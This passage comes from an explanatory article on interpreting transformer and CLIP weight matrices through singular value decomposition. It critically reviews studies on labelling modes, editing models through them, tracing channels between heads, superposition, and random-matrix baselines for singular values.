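- It multiplies the weights that read each coordinate by that coordinate's learned factor, and moves the learned bias into the head's own bias.
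- It ignores the division, which changes a vector's length but not its direction.
- It removes the direction (1, 1, …, 1) from everything the head reads or writes. Subtracting the mean deletes this direction before any later layer can use it.

Without the last step, a mode could have a large singular value because of information that the rest of the network never receives.

Each mode's writing direction then goes through the final normalisation and the projection matrix. CLIP's image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions of the shared space, so SITH subtracts the average image vector from the projected mode and the average phrase vector from each phrase. The average image vector comes from a collection of 12 million captioned images. Gentile and colleagues call SITH "data-free", but although the decomposition uses no data, the labels depend on this average.

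### How COMP chooses the words

The simplest label for a mode is a list of the nearest phrases. Gentile and colleagues give the example of a mode that represents a red apple. If the available phrases are "red" and "apple", the nearest one captures only half of the meaning. They therefore approximate each direction as a weighted sum of phrases, with no negative weights.

A standard way to find such a sum is non-negative orthogonal matching pursuit. It picks the phrase closest to the direction, subtracts what that phrase explains, and then picks the phrase closest to the remainder, called the residual. After each pick, it recalculates all the weights to make the approximation as close as possible, and it stops after K phrases. This reduces the error efficiently but often produces a list of unrelated phrases, because each new phrase is chosen only to match the residual.

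COMP, or Coherent Orthogonal Matching Pursuit, adds a preference for phrases that resemble those already on the list. It gives a candidate phrase γ the score

score(γ) = r·γ + λ × (average similarity of γ to the phrases already chosen)

where r is the residual and λ sets the strength of the preference. For the first phrase, only r·γ counts. With λ = 0, COMP is the same as ordinary matching pursuit.

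A small example shows how λ affects the choice. Suppose that a mode points along (0.8, 0.6, 0) and that there are three concepts, "red" at (1, 0, 0), "scarlet" at (2/3, 1/3, 2/3) and "telephone" at (0, 0.6, 0.8). All four vectors have length one. "Red" is the closest, with a dot product of 0.8, so COMP picks it first with a weight of 0.8. The residual is (0, 0.6, 0). With λ = 0.3, the scores for the second pick are:

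| Candidate | Match with residual | Similarity to "red" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "scarlet" | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.67 = 0.40 |
| "telephone" | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.36 |

COMP picks "scarlet", whereas ordinary matching pursuit would pick "telephone". With recalculated weights, "red" and "scarlet" have a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the mode, compared with 0.88 for "red" and "telephone". COMP's list is somewhat less accurate but easier to summarise.

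### Coherence against fidelity

Gentile and colleagues took the phrases from ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge, and tried lists of 5, 10, 20 and 50 phrases. They scored the lists on fidelity and interpretability. Fidelity is the cosine similarity between a mode's direction and its approximation. For interpretability, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini rated how well the phrases fit a single theme, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (clearly one theme).

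Lists of the nearest phrases were highly coherent but had low fidelity, and longer lists hardly improved it. Ordinary matching pursuit had high fidelity but low coherence, even with only five phrases. COMP scored between them and offered the best compromise. Gentile and colleagues graph these scores without giving exact values. In the supplementary graphs for layers 20 to 22, the fidelity scale ends at 0.7, and a cosine of 0.7 means the phrases account for about half of a direction's squared length. Gentile and colleagues suggest that the remainder is partly noise or information with no nameable meaning. Converting the approximation back into the residual stream also adds some error.

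COMP rates higher on interpretability partly because it selects phrases for their similarity to each other, and GPT-5-mini rated how well the phrases went together. GPT-5-mini saw only the phrases and their weights, so a high rating shows that the list is coherent but doesn't establish that the mode itself is coherent.

Two other checks are more informative. In the first, the researchers replaced the last layer's writing directions with approximations built from the phrases, and classification accuracy on four datasets barely changed. So the phrases capture most of what those tasks need from the layer's heads, though this may not be much, since 23 layers have already processed the image.

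In the second check, they retrieved the images closest to each mode and had a language model rate how well those images matched the phrases. SITH scored higher than TextSpan, an earlier method that labels whole heads from their activations. However, they gave the model generous rating instructions, telling it to be imaginative and to accept symbolic or metaphorical connections. They also did not include random directions in the comparison.

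Both fidelity and interpretability were lower in earlier layers. As with language models, the projection could be the cause, since CLIP learned it for the end of the network. The phrases could also be the cause, because early layers tend to detect simple visual patterns, while ConceptNet mostly contains higher-level concepts.

### Colours, letters and pairs

Many heads have a theme, and each of their modes covers part of it. Head 8 of the last layer deals with colours. Its first mode writes red ("pink red", "red telephone", "scarlet reds"), its second purple and its third blue. Head 0 of the same layer deals with materials such as leather and paper. Head 11 deals with letters, and some of the images closest to its modes have watermarks containing those letters. In layer 20, the first mode of head 4 seems to represent the number two, with phrases such as "two girls", "comedy duos" and "two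 credit cards".

Other lists are harder to summarise. The list for one mode of the materials head combines steel with drinks, and another list, about glass, includes "nanotherapeutics" and "vodka luges".

Gentile and colleagues also labelled the reading directions, with slightly lower fidelity. A mode's reading and writing directions often belong to the same theme, but the pairs are puzzling as rules for turning inputs into outputs. In the colour head, the second mode reads orange and writes purple, and the third reads yellow and writes blue. It would be odd for CLIP to describe orange objects as purple. An orange patch probably activates several modes, and the head writes the sum of their outputs. If so, a single mode doesn't fully explain how the head treats a colour, even if both of its labels are correct.

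### Editing the model by its labels

If the labels are right, changing the singular values of selected modes should change CLIP's behaviour in predictable ways. Gentile and colleagues tested this on three kinds of task, using the labels to choose which modes to change.

The first task used Waterbirds, a set of images in which some birds appear against the wrong background, such as a land bird over water. CLIP tends to rely on the background. GPT-5-mini rated from 1 to 5 how strongly each mode's phrases referred to an outdoor location, and the researchers set the singular value to zero for every mode that scored 3 or more.

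The second task was to make CLIP return safe content even for unsafe queries. The edit set the singular values of clearly unsafe modes to zero and those of moderately unsafe modes to −1. The negative value reverses a mode's output, which is arguably a stronger intervention than setting it to zero. The benchmark measures how often the correct safe item is among the top ten results.

For the third task, ordinary classification, they compared each mode's phrases with concepts related to the class names. They then scaled up the singular values of relevant modes and scaled down those of irrelevant ones by at most 20 per cent.

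| Test | Before (%) | After (%) | For comparison (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, all images | 73.5 | 82.7 | Random modes 72.0, TextSpan 81.8 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 47.9 | 70.6 | Random modes 45.1, TextSpan 68.0 |
| Unsafe image queries | 38.9 | 40.4 | Safe-CLIP 62.3 |
| Unsafe text queries | 29.3 | 29.5 | Safe-CLIP 46.3 |
| Safe image queries | 77.0 | 77.3 | Safe-CLIP 73.9 |
| Safe text queries | 75.1 | 74.5 | Safe-CLIP 69.2 |
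| Flower species | 76.5 | 77.5 | Random scaling 76.4 |
| Aircraft models | 36.6 | 36.9 | Random scaling 36.3 |
| Textures | 50.1 | 50.9 | Random scaling 49.9 |

The Waterbirds result is the strongest. Removing the same number of random modes lowered accuracy, so the labels do contain information about which modes carry the background. But they may not need to be accurate for individual modes. TextSpan, which removes whole heads, raised worst-group accuracy by 20.1 points, compared with 22.7 for SITH, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from identifying the right heads. A stricter control would remove random modes from the same heads. A gain of this size also doesn't require decomposing weights. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Zhao, 2026) reported a 22.6 per cent increase in worst-group accuracy on a popular dataset of this kind after removing background concepts from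 CLIP's embeddings.

The safety edit had very little effect. It improved results on unsafe image queries by 1.5 points, a gain that Gentile and colleagues emphasise, but Safe-CLIP, a version of CLIP with additional safety training, did far better on both unsafe image and text queries. Safe-CLIP started from a different CLIP model, so the comparison is not exact. The edit changed only the image encoder, so it could not alter how CLIP represents unsafe text queries, which may explain why results on those queries barely changed.

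The classification gains were consistent but small, at one percentage point or less. Adjusting singular values can adapt CLIP more effectively when training sets their values. *CLIP-SVD* (Koleilat, 2026) adjusted only 0.04 per cent of the model's parameters this way and obtained state-of-the-art results on 21 datasets with few training examples. This result shows that the modes are useful units for adjusting a network, but it does not depend on the modes being labelled correctly.

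### What the phrases and the formula build in

A label can contain only concepts from the pool. Gentile and colleagues compared ConceptNet's 1.35 million entries with three smaller pools of about 3,500, 15,000 and 153,000. ConceptNet gave the highest fidelity with every method and list length. But a much larger pool is likely to contain a closer match for almost any direction, including a meaningless one, so the higher fidelity does not show that the modes are meaningful.

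The smaller pools are also biased. One excludes near-duplicates, so its labels cannot distinguish "cherry red" from "scarlet red". Two exclude unsafe terms, so a mode that represents violence would get an innocent label and the safety edit would miss it.

The meaning of a ConceptNet phrase also depends on how CLIP's text encoder represents it. The lists for the colour head include "yellow fever", "orange revolution" and "purple states", which refer to a disease and to politics, but the text encoder apparently places them near the colours they mention. A reader can infer the colour from the rest of the list, but would be misled by taking a single phrase literally.

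The coherence weight λ also affects the labels, but less visibly. In the example with "red", COMP selects "scarlet" only if λ is above 0.24. Gentile and colleagues tested values of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so the second word of that label would depend on which value an analyst used. The effect matters most for modes that combine unrelated things, because COMP penalises dissimilar concepts and a mode for a red apple, for example, needs two of them. A higher λ can therefore make a mixed mode look as if it had a single theme. Repeating the procedure with λ = 0 would help to reveal such cases, and applying COMP to random directions would show how much coherence it produces by itself.

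Because the weights cannot be negative, each list describes only one end of a direction. A mode's sign is arbitrary, so which end gets described is arbitrary too. If the colour head's second mode had the opposite sign, COMP would have to label the opposite ends, and "orange" and "purple" would not describe them.

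## Do the modes do what their labels say?

A mode's word list doesn't establish that the mode is active at the right moments, or that its activity differs between the cases the network has to tell apart. Ahmad and colleagues found an example in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, both numbered from zero. The top OV mode of head 11.7 (layer 11, head 7) writes "herself", "Her", "her", "hers" and "She", and its singular value of 22.07 is the largest of the pronoun modes they list. They gave the model sentences such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't", which should continue with "he", and similar sentences about women. The head's input, projected onto the mode's reading direction, averaged 0.755 for men and 0.774 for women.

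This mode pushes the model towards feminine pronouns by almost the same amount for men and women. Its output, which is the projection multiplied by the singular value, differs by only 0.4 between them. The top mode of head 10.9 has a similar word list and a much smaller singular value, 9.15. Its projection averages −0.273 for men and 0.652 for women, so its output differs by 8.5, about 20 times as much. An analyst with only the word lists and singular values would pick the wrong mode to explain how GPT-2 chooses a pronoun.

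Researchers therefore intervene on modes and observe what changes. An intervention can support the claim that a mode is necessary for some task, that it is sufficient on its own, or that its label correctly describes its function. None of these claims implies the others. For instance, deleting the top mode of head 11.7 might change many predictions even if the mode does not help the model distinguish men from women.

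### Removing one mode

The simplest intervention subtracts a single mode k from the matrix:

W′ = W − σₖuₖvₖᵀ

Removing a mode is the same as setting its singular value to zero, and it leaves the other modes unchanged. If nothing later in the network changes in response, the logit of token t for an input x falls by σₖ(vₖ·x)s_t, where s_t is the token's score in the writing direction's vocabulary projection. If that product is negative, the logit rises.

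Millidge and Black tested this on head 3 of layer 22 in GPT-2 Medium. They gave the model a prompt that strongly called for the word "fire" and removed different modes of the head one at a time. The log-probability of "fire" fell much more when they removed the "fire" mode than when they removed others. It rose when they removed a mode they had labelled "ice", so that mode must have been lowering it on this prompt.

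Both effects fit the labels, but the test is easier to pass than it looks. Layer 22 is near the end of a 24-layer model, and the output matrix used to label the modes also converts the head's output into logits. A mode with a high score for "fire" will therefore almost certainly raise that word's logit when it is active in the right direction. The experiment also shows that the mode was active on this prompt and that the remaining layers did not cancel its effect. Removing a mode from an early layer would be a harder test of its label, because many layers would process the change before it reached the output.

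Millidge and Black acknowledge that removing one mode rarely changes the network's overall behaviour, even when it clearly shifts one logit. They attribute this to processing that is spread over many heads and MLPs. The fire mode thus contributes to the prediction but does not produce it alone. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) cites earlier findings that later layers can compensate for a missing component, so a mode may contribute to the model's output even if removing it has little effect.

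### Learning which modes a task needs

Removing modes one at a time misses those that can stand in for each other, and there are far too many combinations to try. Ahmad and colleagues instead let an optimiser choose the combination. They decomposed every QK, OV and MLP matrix in GPT-2 Small, with the biases included, and gave each mode a mask value m between 0 and 1:

W̃ = m₁σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + mᵣσᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

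The weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only the mask values to minimise

loss = KL(p ‖ p_m) + λ(m₁ + m₂ + …)

Here p is the original model's distribution over next tokens and p_m is the masked model's. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The other term is a penalty that adds λ, set to 0.00015, for each unit of mask value. A mode keeps a high mask value only if lowering it would increase the KL divergence by more than it reduces the penalty.

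In OV and MLP matrices, a low mask value replaces most of a mode's input with input from a corrupted prompt, which differs slightly from the original and has a different correct answer. For a mask value m, the mode's input is mx + (1 − m)x_corrupt. This keeps the inputs to later layers realistic. It also explains why the top mode of head 11.7 received a mask value of only 0.000013. The mode responds almost equally to men and women, so replacing one prompt with the other makes no difference to it. Its low value means that it carries no information about the person's gender, not that it can be safely deleted. In QK matrices, a low value shrinks the mode.

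The researchers trained separate masks for three tasks:

- In indirect object identification, the model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".
- In the pronoun task, it must choose "he" or "she", as in the sentence about David.
- In the greater-than task, it must complete a phrase such as "from the year 1314 to the year 13" with a number above 14.

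They counted a mode as kept if its mask value was above 0.01.

| Task | Modes kept (%) | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked and full model (%) | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 8.7 | 0.21 | 70 and 79 | 77 |
| Pronoun | 3.2 | 0.13 | 75 and 77 | 86 |
| Greater-than | 4.8 | 0.23 | Not given | 33 |

The pronoun result is good, and the indirect-object result is fair. Ahmad and colleagues also call the loss on the greater-than task minimal, but their figures don't support this. Exact match presumably means that the masked model gave the same answer as the full model, which happened only a third of the time. The masked model's different answers could still be correct, because many years come after 1314, but we can't tell without an accuracy figure.

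A small percentage can still be a large number of modes. GPT-2 Small has about 37,000 modes in its attention and MLP matrices, so the indirect-object mask keeps roughly 3,200 and the pronoun mask about 1,200. To explain how the model does either task, someone would have to label every mode in that task's mask.

The kept modes reproduced the model's predictions much better than modes chosen at random or by the size of their singular values. Some of this advantage is expected, because only the kept modes came from masks trained for a low KL divergence. Still, the comparison confirms that the singular value is a poor guide to which modes a task needs.

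The masks also make the explanation depend on data. The modes come from the weights, but the choice among them comes from 1,000 training prompts for each of the indirect-object and pronoun tasks and 2,000 for greater-than, plus their corrupted versions. An analyst must know in advance which behaviour to look for, and may get a different set of modes with different prompts.

A mask value near zero does not prove that a mode has no function, even on the task in question. In head 9.1, one QK mode gave its highest score to the relevant year in 90.9 per cent of greater-than prompts, yet its mask value was 0.00003. Another mode did so in only 72.7 per cent of prompts but had a mask value of 1. When several modes do the same job, the penalty favours dropping the weaker ones. A label such as "attends to the year" would fit both modes, so it could not be used to predict which one the mask would keep.

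A high mask value does not confirm a label either. Ahmad and colleagues assigned separate functions to three QK modes of head 9.6, which earlier researchers had identified as copying names. They interpreted one mode as picking out the first token of the text (mask value 0.53), another as separating people from actions (0.64), and a third as signalling how prominent a named entity is (0.97). The third mode gave scores of 4.1 to 5.7 to names at their first mention, but it also gave the word "and" 2.9 to 3.9, more than the 2.1 it gave a repeated "Kevin". The mode clearly matters for the task, but "named entities" is at best an approximate description of what it responds to.

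### Exchanging "he" and "she"

The same study also tests word labels more directly. For each OV mode associated with gendered pronouns, the researchers replaced the projection onto the reading direction with its average over prompts about the other gender. They added the resulting change to the final state of the residual stream, just before the output matrix. In some runs, they multiplied the change by up to 20.

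| Modes changed | Prompts | Pronoun switched, no amplification (%) | Amplified 2 times (%) | Amplified 5 times (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All gendered | About men | 83.5 | 100 | 100 |
| All gendered | About women | 4.7 | 67.0 | 100 |
| Masculine only | About men | 8.9 | 43.0 | 100 |
| Feminine only | About women | 2.8 | 12.3 | 99.1 |

The runs without amplification are the most informative because they use values the model itself produces. In prompts about men, changing all the gendered modes usually turned "he" into "she". In prompts about women, it rarely turned "she" into "he", although it reduced the average lead of "she" over "he" from 2.84 logits to 1.01. The labelled modes matter in both cases, but something else also supports "she". The top mode of head 11.7 may be part of the reason, since it favours feminine pronouns whatever the prompt. Changing only the masculine or only the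 feminine modes had little effect, so neither group produces the result by itself.

Ahmad and colleagues emphasise that they flipped the predictions with perfect accuracy, but this required amplification. At a factor of 20, the correct pronoun went from about 2.5 logits ahead to more than 40 behind, far outside the model's normal range. A large enough push towards feminine tokens, applied just before the output matrix, will produce "she" whether or not the model normally uses that direction. Ahmad and colleagues also report no comparison with modes unrelated to gender. The test without amplification is still good evidence for the pronoun labels as a group, because the labels correctly predicted which tokens would change and in which direction.

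### Detectors and effectors in MLPs

*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (Xue and Andrzejak, 2026) treats each mode of an MLP matrix as a detector-effector unit, where the reading direction is the detector and the writing direction is the effector. Its method, Subspace Contribution Analysis, measures how much each unit contributes directly to a prediction. Xue and Andrzejak report that on GPT-2 models it identifies the dominant units orders of magnitude faster than methods that train an additional network, such as sparse autoencoders and cross-layer transcoders (networks that learn to imitate a model's MLPs).

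SVD has the practical advantage of being fast, since it needs no training. Xue and Andrzejak also stress that their units stay faithful to the original weights. But any exact way of writing a matrix as a sum is faithful, including a sum over single neurons, so faithfulness does not show that SVD's units are the right ones.

A direct contribution means different things for different matrices. The second MLP matrix writes straight to the residual stream, so apart from the final rescaling, its modes' contributions to a logit add up exactly to the matrix's total. This total leaves out any effect the modes have through later layers.

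In the first matrix, the modes' outputs are summed before the nonlinear function g is applied, so their effects on a neuron's activation do not simply add up. Suppose that g is ReLU, and that one mode adds −1 to a neuron's input while another adds 2. Together they produce an activation of 1. The first mode alone would produce 0, yet removing it from the pair raises the activation to 2. The effect of a mode of the first matrix therefore depends on which other modes are active.

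### Channels between heads

A mode's output matters only if a later part of the network uses it. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) looked for modes through which one attention head sends information to another. They used a circuit, or group of components that work together, that performs the task about Mary and John in GPT-2 Small. Wang and colleagues had mapped this circuit in 2022. Its mover heads copy whichever name they attend to. Duplicate-token heads detect that John has already appeared, and inhibition heads pass on a signal that makes the mover heads attend less to John.

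Elhage and colleagues had proposed a composition score for how strongly an earlier matrix A feeds a later matrix B:

score = ‖BA‖ / (‖B‖ ‖A‖)

The bars stand for the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Merullo and colleagues found this score too noisy to use on whole heads of GPT-2 Small, because pairs known to work together did not reliably score higher than random pairs. They replaced A with one of its modes, σuvᵀ. The singular value σ and the reading direction v then cancel out, leaving ‖Bu‖ / ‖B‖, so a mode's score depends only on how strongly the later matrix B responds to its writing direction u.

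For example, let B be the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), whose squared entries sum to 10. B stretches the direction (1, 1)/√2 by 3, so a mode that writes along it scores 3/√10, or 0.95. A mode that writes along (1, −1)/√2 scores 1/√10, or 0.32.

In GPT-2 Small, one of the 64 modes of inhibition head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above that head's average when paired with mover head 9.9. The other inhibition heads also had a single dominant mode. The inhibition score is the mover head's attention to Mary minus its attention to John. Setting one such mode's singular value to zero generally reduced this score by 7 to 14 per cent, but had little effect for head 7.3.

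We would expect reductions of this size if several heads send the same signal. In the reverse experiment, the researchers kept only the best-connected mode in each inhibition head and deleted the rest, and the average inhibition score fell from 0.7 to 0.3. When they instead kept the mode with the largest singular value in each head, the score fell to 0.04. A few modes therefore carry almost half of the signal, and singular values alone would not have identified them.

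To find out what the signal means, Merullo and colleagues replaced the whole output of an inhibition head with αu, where u is the writing direction of the head's best-connected mode, and varied α. They tested this on 200 sentences, half of them with the recipient's name first. A negative α made the mover head avoid whichever name came first, and a positive α made it avoid whichever came second. Random heads and modes outside the channel did not have this effect. The mode therefore encodes the position of the name to avoid, whatever the name is, which a list of words could not express.

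Makelov and colleagues had warned that such interventions can create an illusion by changing the output through a direction that the model does not normally use. Merullo and colleagues responded by swapping the values of the inhibition modes between nearly identical sentences. This removed 97.5 per cent of the model's preference for the correct name and switched its answer in 35 per cent of cases. On the same two measures, Makelov and colleagues had reported −8 and 0 per cent for a baseline, and 111.5 and 45.1 per cent for an optimised direction. The modes come close to the optimised direction without any training, although most answers did not switch.

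One mode is enough to choose between two names, but not between more items. In another task, the model read a shopping list, then a shuffled version with one item missing, and had to name the missing item. By varying three modes from three inhibition heads together, the researchers could direct the mover head to each position in a short list. The settings that selected each position formed regions, which became small and fragmented with about nine or ten items. Using settings from the region for the correct position raised accuracy on three-item lists from 64 to 86 per cent. The researchers had to know the answer to choose these settings, so the result shows that they could control the model, but it doesn't give the model a better way to solve the task.

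A high composition score shows that a later head can read a mode, but not that it does so on a particular task. Merullo and colleagues searched the weights for new connections and found a mode in head 8.3 with a strong link to mover head 9.9, but removing the mode changed the inhibition score by less than 0.01. Head 8.3's attention patterns suggested that it marks plausible continuations of the text, but adding the mode's writing direction to the stream had inconsistent effects on the mover head's attention. The method also found no dominant mode between a previous-token head and an induction head known to work together. It worked best where earlier research had already established what the heads do. The researchers also found an inhibition head in Pythia-160M that communicates mainly through one mode, so the channel is not unique to GPT-2.

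### Which modes make a head attend

The composition score is the same for every input, but Franco and Crovella found that the QK modes a head relies on vary with the input. They split each attention score into the contributions of the head's 64 modes. They treated the largest set of contributions whose sum is zero or less as noise, and the rest as signal. If the contributions were 6, 4, 2, −0.5 and −1.5, the last three would sum to zero, leaving 6 and 4 as the signal. On 256 prompts like the one about Mary and John, the signal typically contained at most 20 modes and often only two or three. Results on ordinary text were similar.

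The number of modes a head used depended on its function. Head 4.11, which attends to the previous token, mainly used one. Inhibition head 8.6 consistently used about six. Head 3.0, which detects repeated tokens, used a broad range, because checking whether two tokens are identical requires comparing them along many directions. Labelling its QK modes one by one would miss what they do together. But Merullo and colleagues found that this head passes information about repeated tokens to the inhibition heads through just two OV modes.

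Franco and Crovella used the signal modes to trace which earlier heads caused a head to attend to a token. If an earlier head adds the vector o to the current token's stream, its contribution is the sum of √σ(u·o) over the signal modes. If it adds o to the earlier token's stream, v replaces u. They started from three mover heads and kept the smallest set of earlier heads that accounted for 70 per cent of the contributions, then repeated the procedure for those heads. The most frequent connections involved 21 heads, including 11 of the 16 known heads that the trace could have reached. The other ten might be errors or parts of the circuit that earlier researchers had missed. Tracing with the full residual stream instead of the signal modes missed most of the known heads.

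They tested the connections by removing or doubling the part of an earlier head's output that lay along the signal modes. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen modes that the later head was not using, which is the kind of within-head comparison that the Waterbirds edit lacked. The interventions usually changed the length of the stream vector by less than 1 per cent. Almost every removal made the model worse at the task, and doubling made it better. But some removals lowered the attention score of mover head 9.6 as expected and still improved the model's answers, so a mode can do what its label says within one head and have the opposite effect on the output.

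The rule for selecting signal modes also ignores large negative contributions, which Franco and Crovella observed are important for keeping a head from attending. Their clearest semantic label applies to a group of modes rather than a single mode. Twelve modes in mover head 9.9 appeared in the signal at least 100 times. The combined length of a token's projection onto these modes' reading directions for the earlier token cleanly separated names from other words.

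These studies assumed that modes line up with the features a head uses, and Franco and colleagues later asked why they should. They trained a small model to store 20 features in ten dimensions, together with an attention head that had to respond to one pair of those features. After training, the head had a single large singular value, and that mode's two directions matched the pair. The match makes sense because a single-mode matrix of a given size scores a pair of vectors highest when its directions lie along those vectors. The two features had also become perpendicular to all the others, which reduced interference.

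The result also held for 20 pairs among 100 features in 50 dimensions, with a different target strength for each pair, and the singular values followed those strengths. Franco and colleagues also proved that a single pair aligns exactly if the features are spread evenly in all directions, and approximately if they overlap only a little. This is a reason to expect meaningful QK modes in a head that looks for a few specific features. However, a real head might have more relevant features than dimensions, and these experiments didn't test that case.

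## What does the decomposition miss?

Two dimensions are enough to show what SVD does when a matrix handles more features than it has modes. Suppose that a matrix W turns three features into three directions, 120 degrees apart, in a two-dimensional stream:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The dot product of any two of these directions is −1/2. Shi and colleagues use this arrangement to show how a network can store three features in two dimensions and still read each one. If only feature 1 is active, with strength t, the stream holds tw₁. Its dot products with the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2, and a ReLU replaces the negative values with zero, leaving t for feature 1 and 0 for the other two. This fails if all three features are active at equal strength, because their vectors sum to zero, just as if no feature were active.

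W has two rows and three columns, so it has only two modes. One valid SVD is:

- singular value √1.5, reading direction (2, −1, −1)/√6, writing direction (1, 0)
- singular value √1.5, reading direction (0, 1, −1)/√2, writing direction (0, 1)

The first mode writes along feature 1's direction. The second writes along a direction that matches no feature, 30 degrees from w₂ and 30 degrees from −w₃. Projecting this direction onto the vocabulary would put feature 2 at one end and feature 3 at the other. Features 2 and 3 are no more opposed to each other than to feature 1, but an analyst might conclude from the projection that the network treats them as opposites.

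The two singular values are equal, so any perpendicular pair of writing directions in the plane would be equally valid, and most pairs match none of the features. Shi and colleagues review a result showing that d directions of length one in m dimensions have the least possible total overlap exactly when WWᵀ is d/m times the identity matrix. All m singular values then equal √(d/m). If a network packed its features to minimise interference, any set of m perpendicular writing directions would therefore be equally valid in its SVD.

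SVD would fail to recover the features even if it had a mode for each one. Without feature 1, two features remain in two dimensions, but they are still 120 degrees apart. The larger mode writes along (0, 1), the direction of the difference between the two features, and the smaller one writes along (1, 0), the direction of their sum with the sign reversed. Neither matches a feature, because SVD can only return perpendicular directions.

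### A matrix may need only some of the features

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites the limit on the number of directions as a key reason researchers do not consider dimensionality reduction methods, including SVD, state of the art. That argument concerns activations. Defenders of SVD reply that a single weight matrix need not read or write all of the thousands of overlapping features the residual stream may hold. If an attention head handles only a few dozen features, each could have its own mode. In the toy model of Franco and colleagues, for instance, the head's largest mode matched the one pair of features the head needed.

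The reply is convincing for an attention head with a narrow function. It is weaker for an MLP, whose modes in GPT-2 cover many unrelated subjects, and weakest for the output matrix, which must distinguish 50,257 tokens with at most 1,024 modes.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) offers some further support for SVD. When features often occur together, a network can arrange them so that interference between them strengthens the signal instead of corrupting it. Principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which a dataset varies most, then amounts to a form of superposition. A few such directions accounted for much of the variation in the study's text data. Small autoencoders (networks that compress their input and rebuild it) trained on these data grouped related words into clusters. If language models do the same, a mode could capture what a cluster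 has in common without separating its members. This would fit the broad themes of many GPT-2 heads, but the study did not decompose a language model's weights.

Some evidence suggests that interference also affects the weights themselves. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread), Turner, Wu and Batson of Anthropic trained a one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They multiplied its matrices together to find how strongly each token directly promotes every other token. The largest weight from "IN" went to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affected a prediction, it made the prediction worse. The researchers attribute the weight to the narrow residual stream, which forces thousands of connections to share 256 dimensions.

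They did not use SVD, but vocabulary projection multiplies a direction by the same kind of output matrix, so interference could also put a token near the top of a mode's list. Not every list is suspect. For a feature that responded to Chinese text, the largest weights pointed to parts of Chinese characters and clearly helped the model. Across the whole model, though, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size.

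### The spectrum of a random matrix

The size of a singular value is no more reliable as a guide to importance. To judge whether a singular value is unusually large or small, we need to know what a matrix looks like before it has learned anything. Suppose that a large matrix has m rows and n columns, with m no greater than n, and that its entries are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation s. By the Marchenko-Pastur law, almost all of its singular values lie between

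σ₋ = s(√n − √m) and σ₊ = s(√n + √m)

and within that range their density is

p(σ) = √((σ₊² − σ²)(σ² − σ₋²)) / (πms²σ)

If its entries were independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation s, a 4,096 × 1,024 matrix, the size of the MLP matrices in GPT-2 Medium, would have singular values from about 32s to 96s. Its largest mode would stretch inputs about three times as much as its smallest, just by chance. A 1,024 × 1,024 matrix of the same kind would have singular values from about zero to 64s.

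Weight matrices follow this law closely at the start of training, so singular values outside the range show that training has changed the matrix. Training may also have changed a matrix whose singular values all lie inside the range, because it could rotate all the reading and writing directions without changing any singular value.

### Small singular values can matter

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, compared BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B with this baseline. They decomposed each attention layer's query, key, value and output matrices separately, without splitting them by head, so their attention modes are not the OV and QK modes of single heads. The query matrices had many singular values above the random range, while those of the attention-output matrices mostly fell within it. In BERT and Pythia, the MLP matrices had singular values both above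 and below the range. In Llama, the MLP matrices that read from the residual stream also had unusually small singular values, but the MLP matrix that writes to the stream did not.

To find out whether the unusual modes had anything to do with the data, the researchers calculated the covariance matrix of each layer's inputs. Its eigenvectors f₁, f₂, … are perpendicular directions that describe how the inputs vary. For each mode k, they took the best match between its reading direction and any of these eigenvectors:

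O_k = the largest value of v_k · f_j over all j

In the first MLP matrix of BERT's block 10, this overlap exceeded 0.5 for modes at both ends of the spectrum and was much lower in between. A random direction in BERT's 768 dimensions would have a best match of only about 0.1. The pattern was similar in the other models wherever the singular values fell outside the random range. The measure counts a match with any eigenvector, including one along which the inputs hardly vary, so a high overlap links a mode to the data but doesn't show that the mode is often active.

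Removing modes tests their importance more directly. Staats and colleagues sorted the singular values of each Pythia matrix by size, split them into ten equal groups, and set one group to zero in all matrices of the same type. They measured the damage by the increase in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse. Removing the largest tenth did the most damage in every type of matrix. But in both types of MLP matrix, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing groups from the middle.

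The small values mattered even more after fine-tuning, which is further training on a specific task. When the researchers fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions, removing the smallest tenth afterwards sharply reduced accuracy, but removing it before fine-tuning kept the final accuracy within the variation between five seeds. The NeurIPS 2025 version of *Small Singular Values Matter* reports that the smallest tenth can be the third most influential part of the spectrum after fine-tuning.

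Staats and colleagues explain this by the shape of the matrices. In a random square matrix, many singular values are close to zero from the start. In an oblong one, such as an MLP matrix, they all start well above zero, so training can reduce a value to make one direction count less. A small singular value there may therefore be something the network has learned.

SVD doesn't require anyone to rank modes by size, but labelling studies have followed that ranking, and the largest tenth did matter most. Millidge and Black, for example, labelled none of the smallest tenth in any MLP matrix. If GPT-2 resembles Pythia, some of the modes they left out still affect its predictions.

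### Modes that look random can matter too

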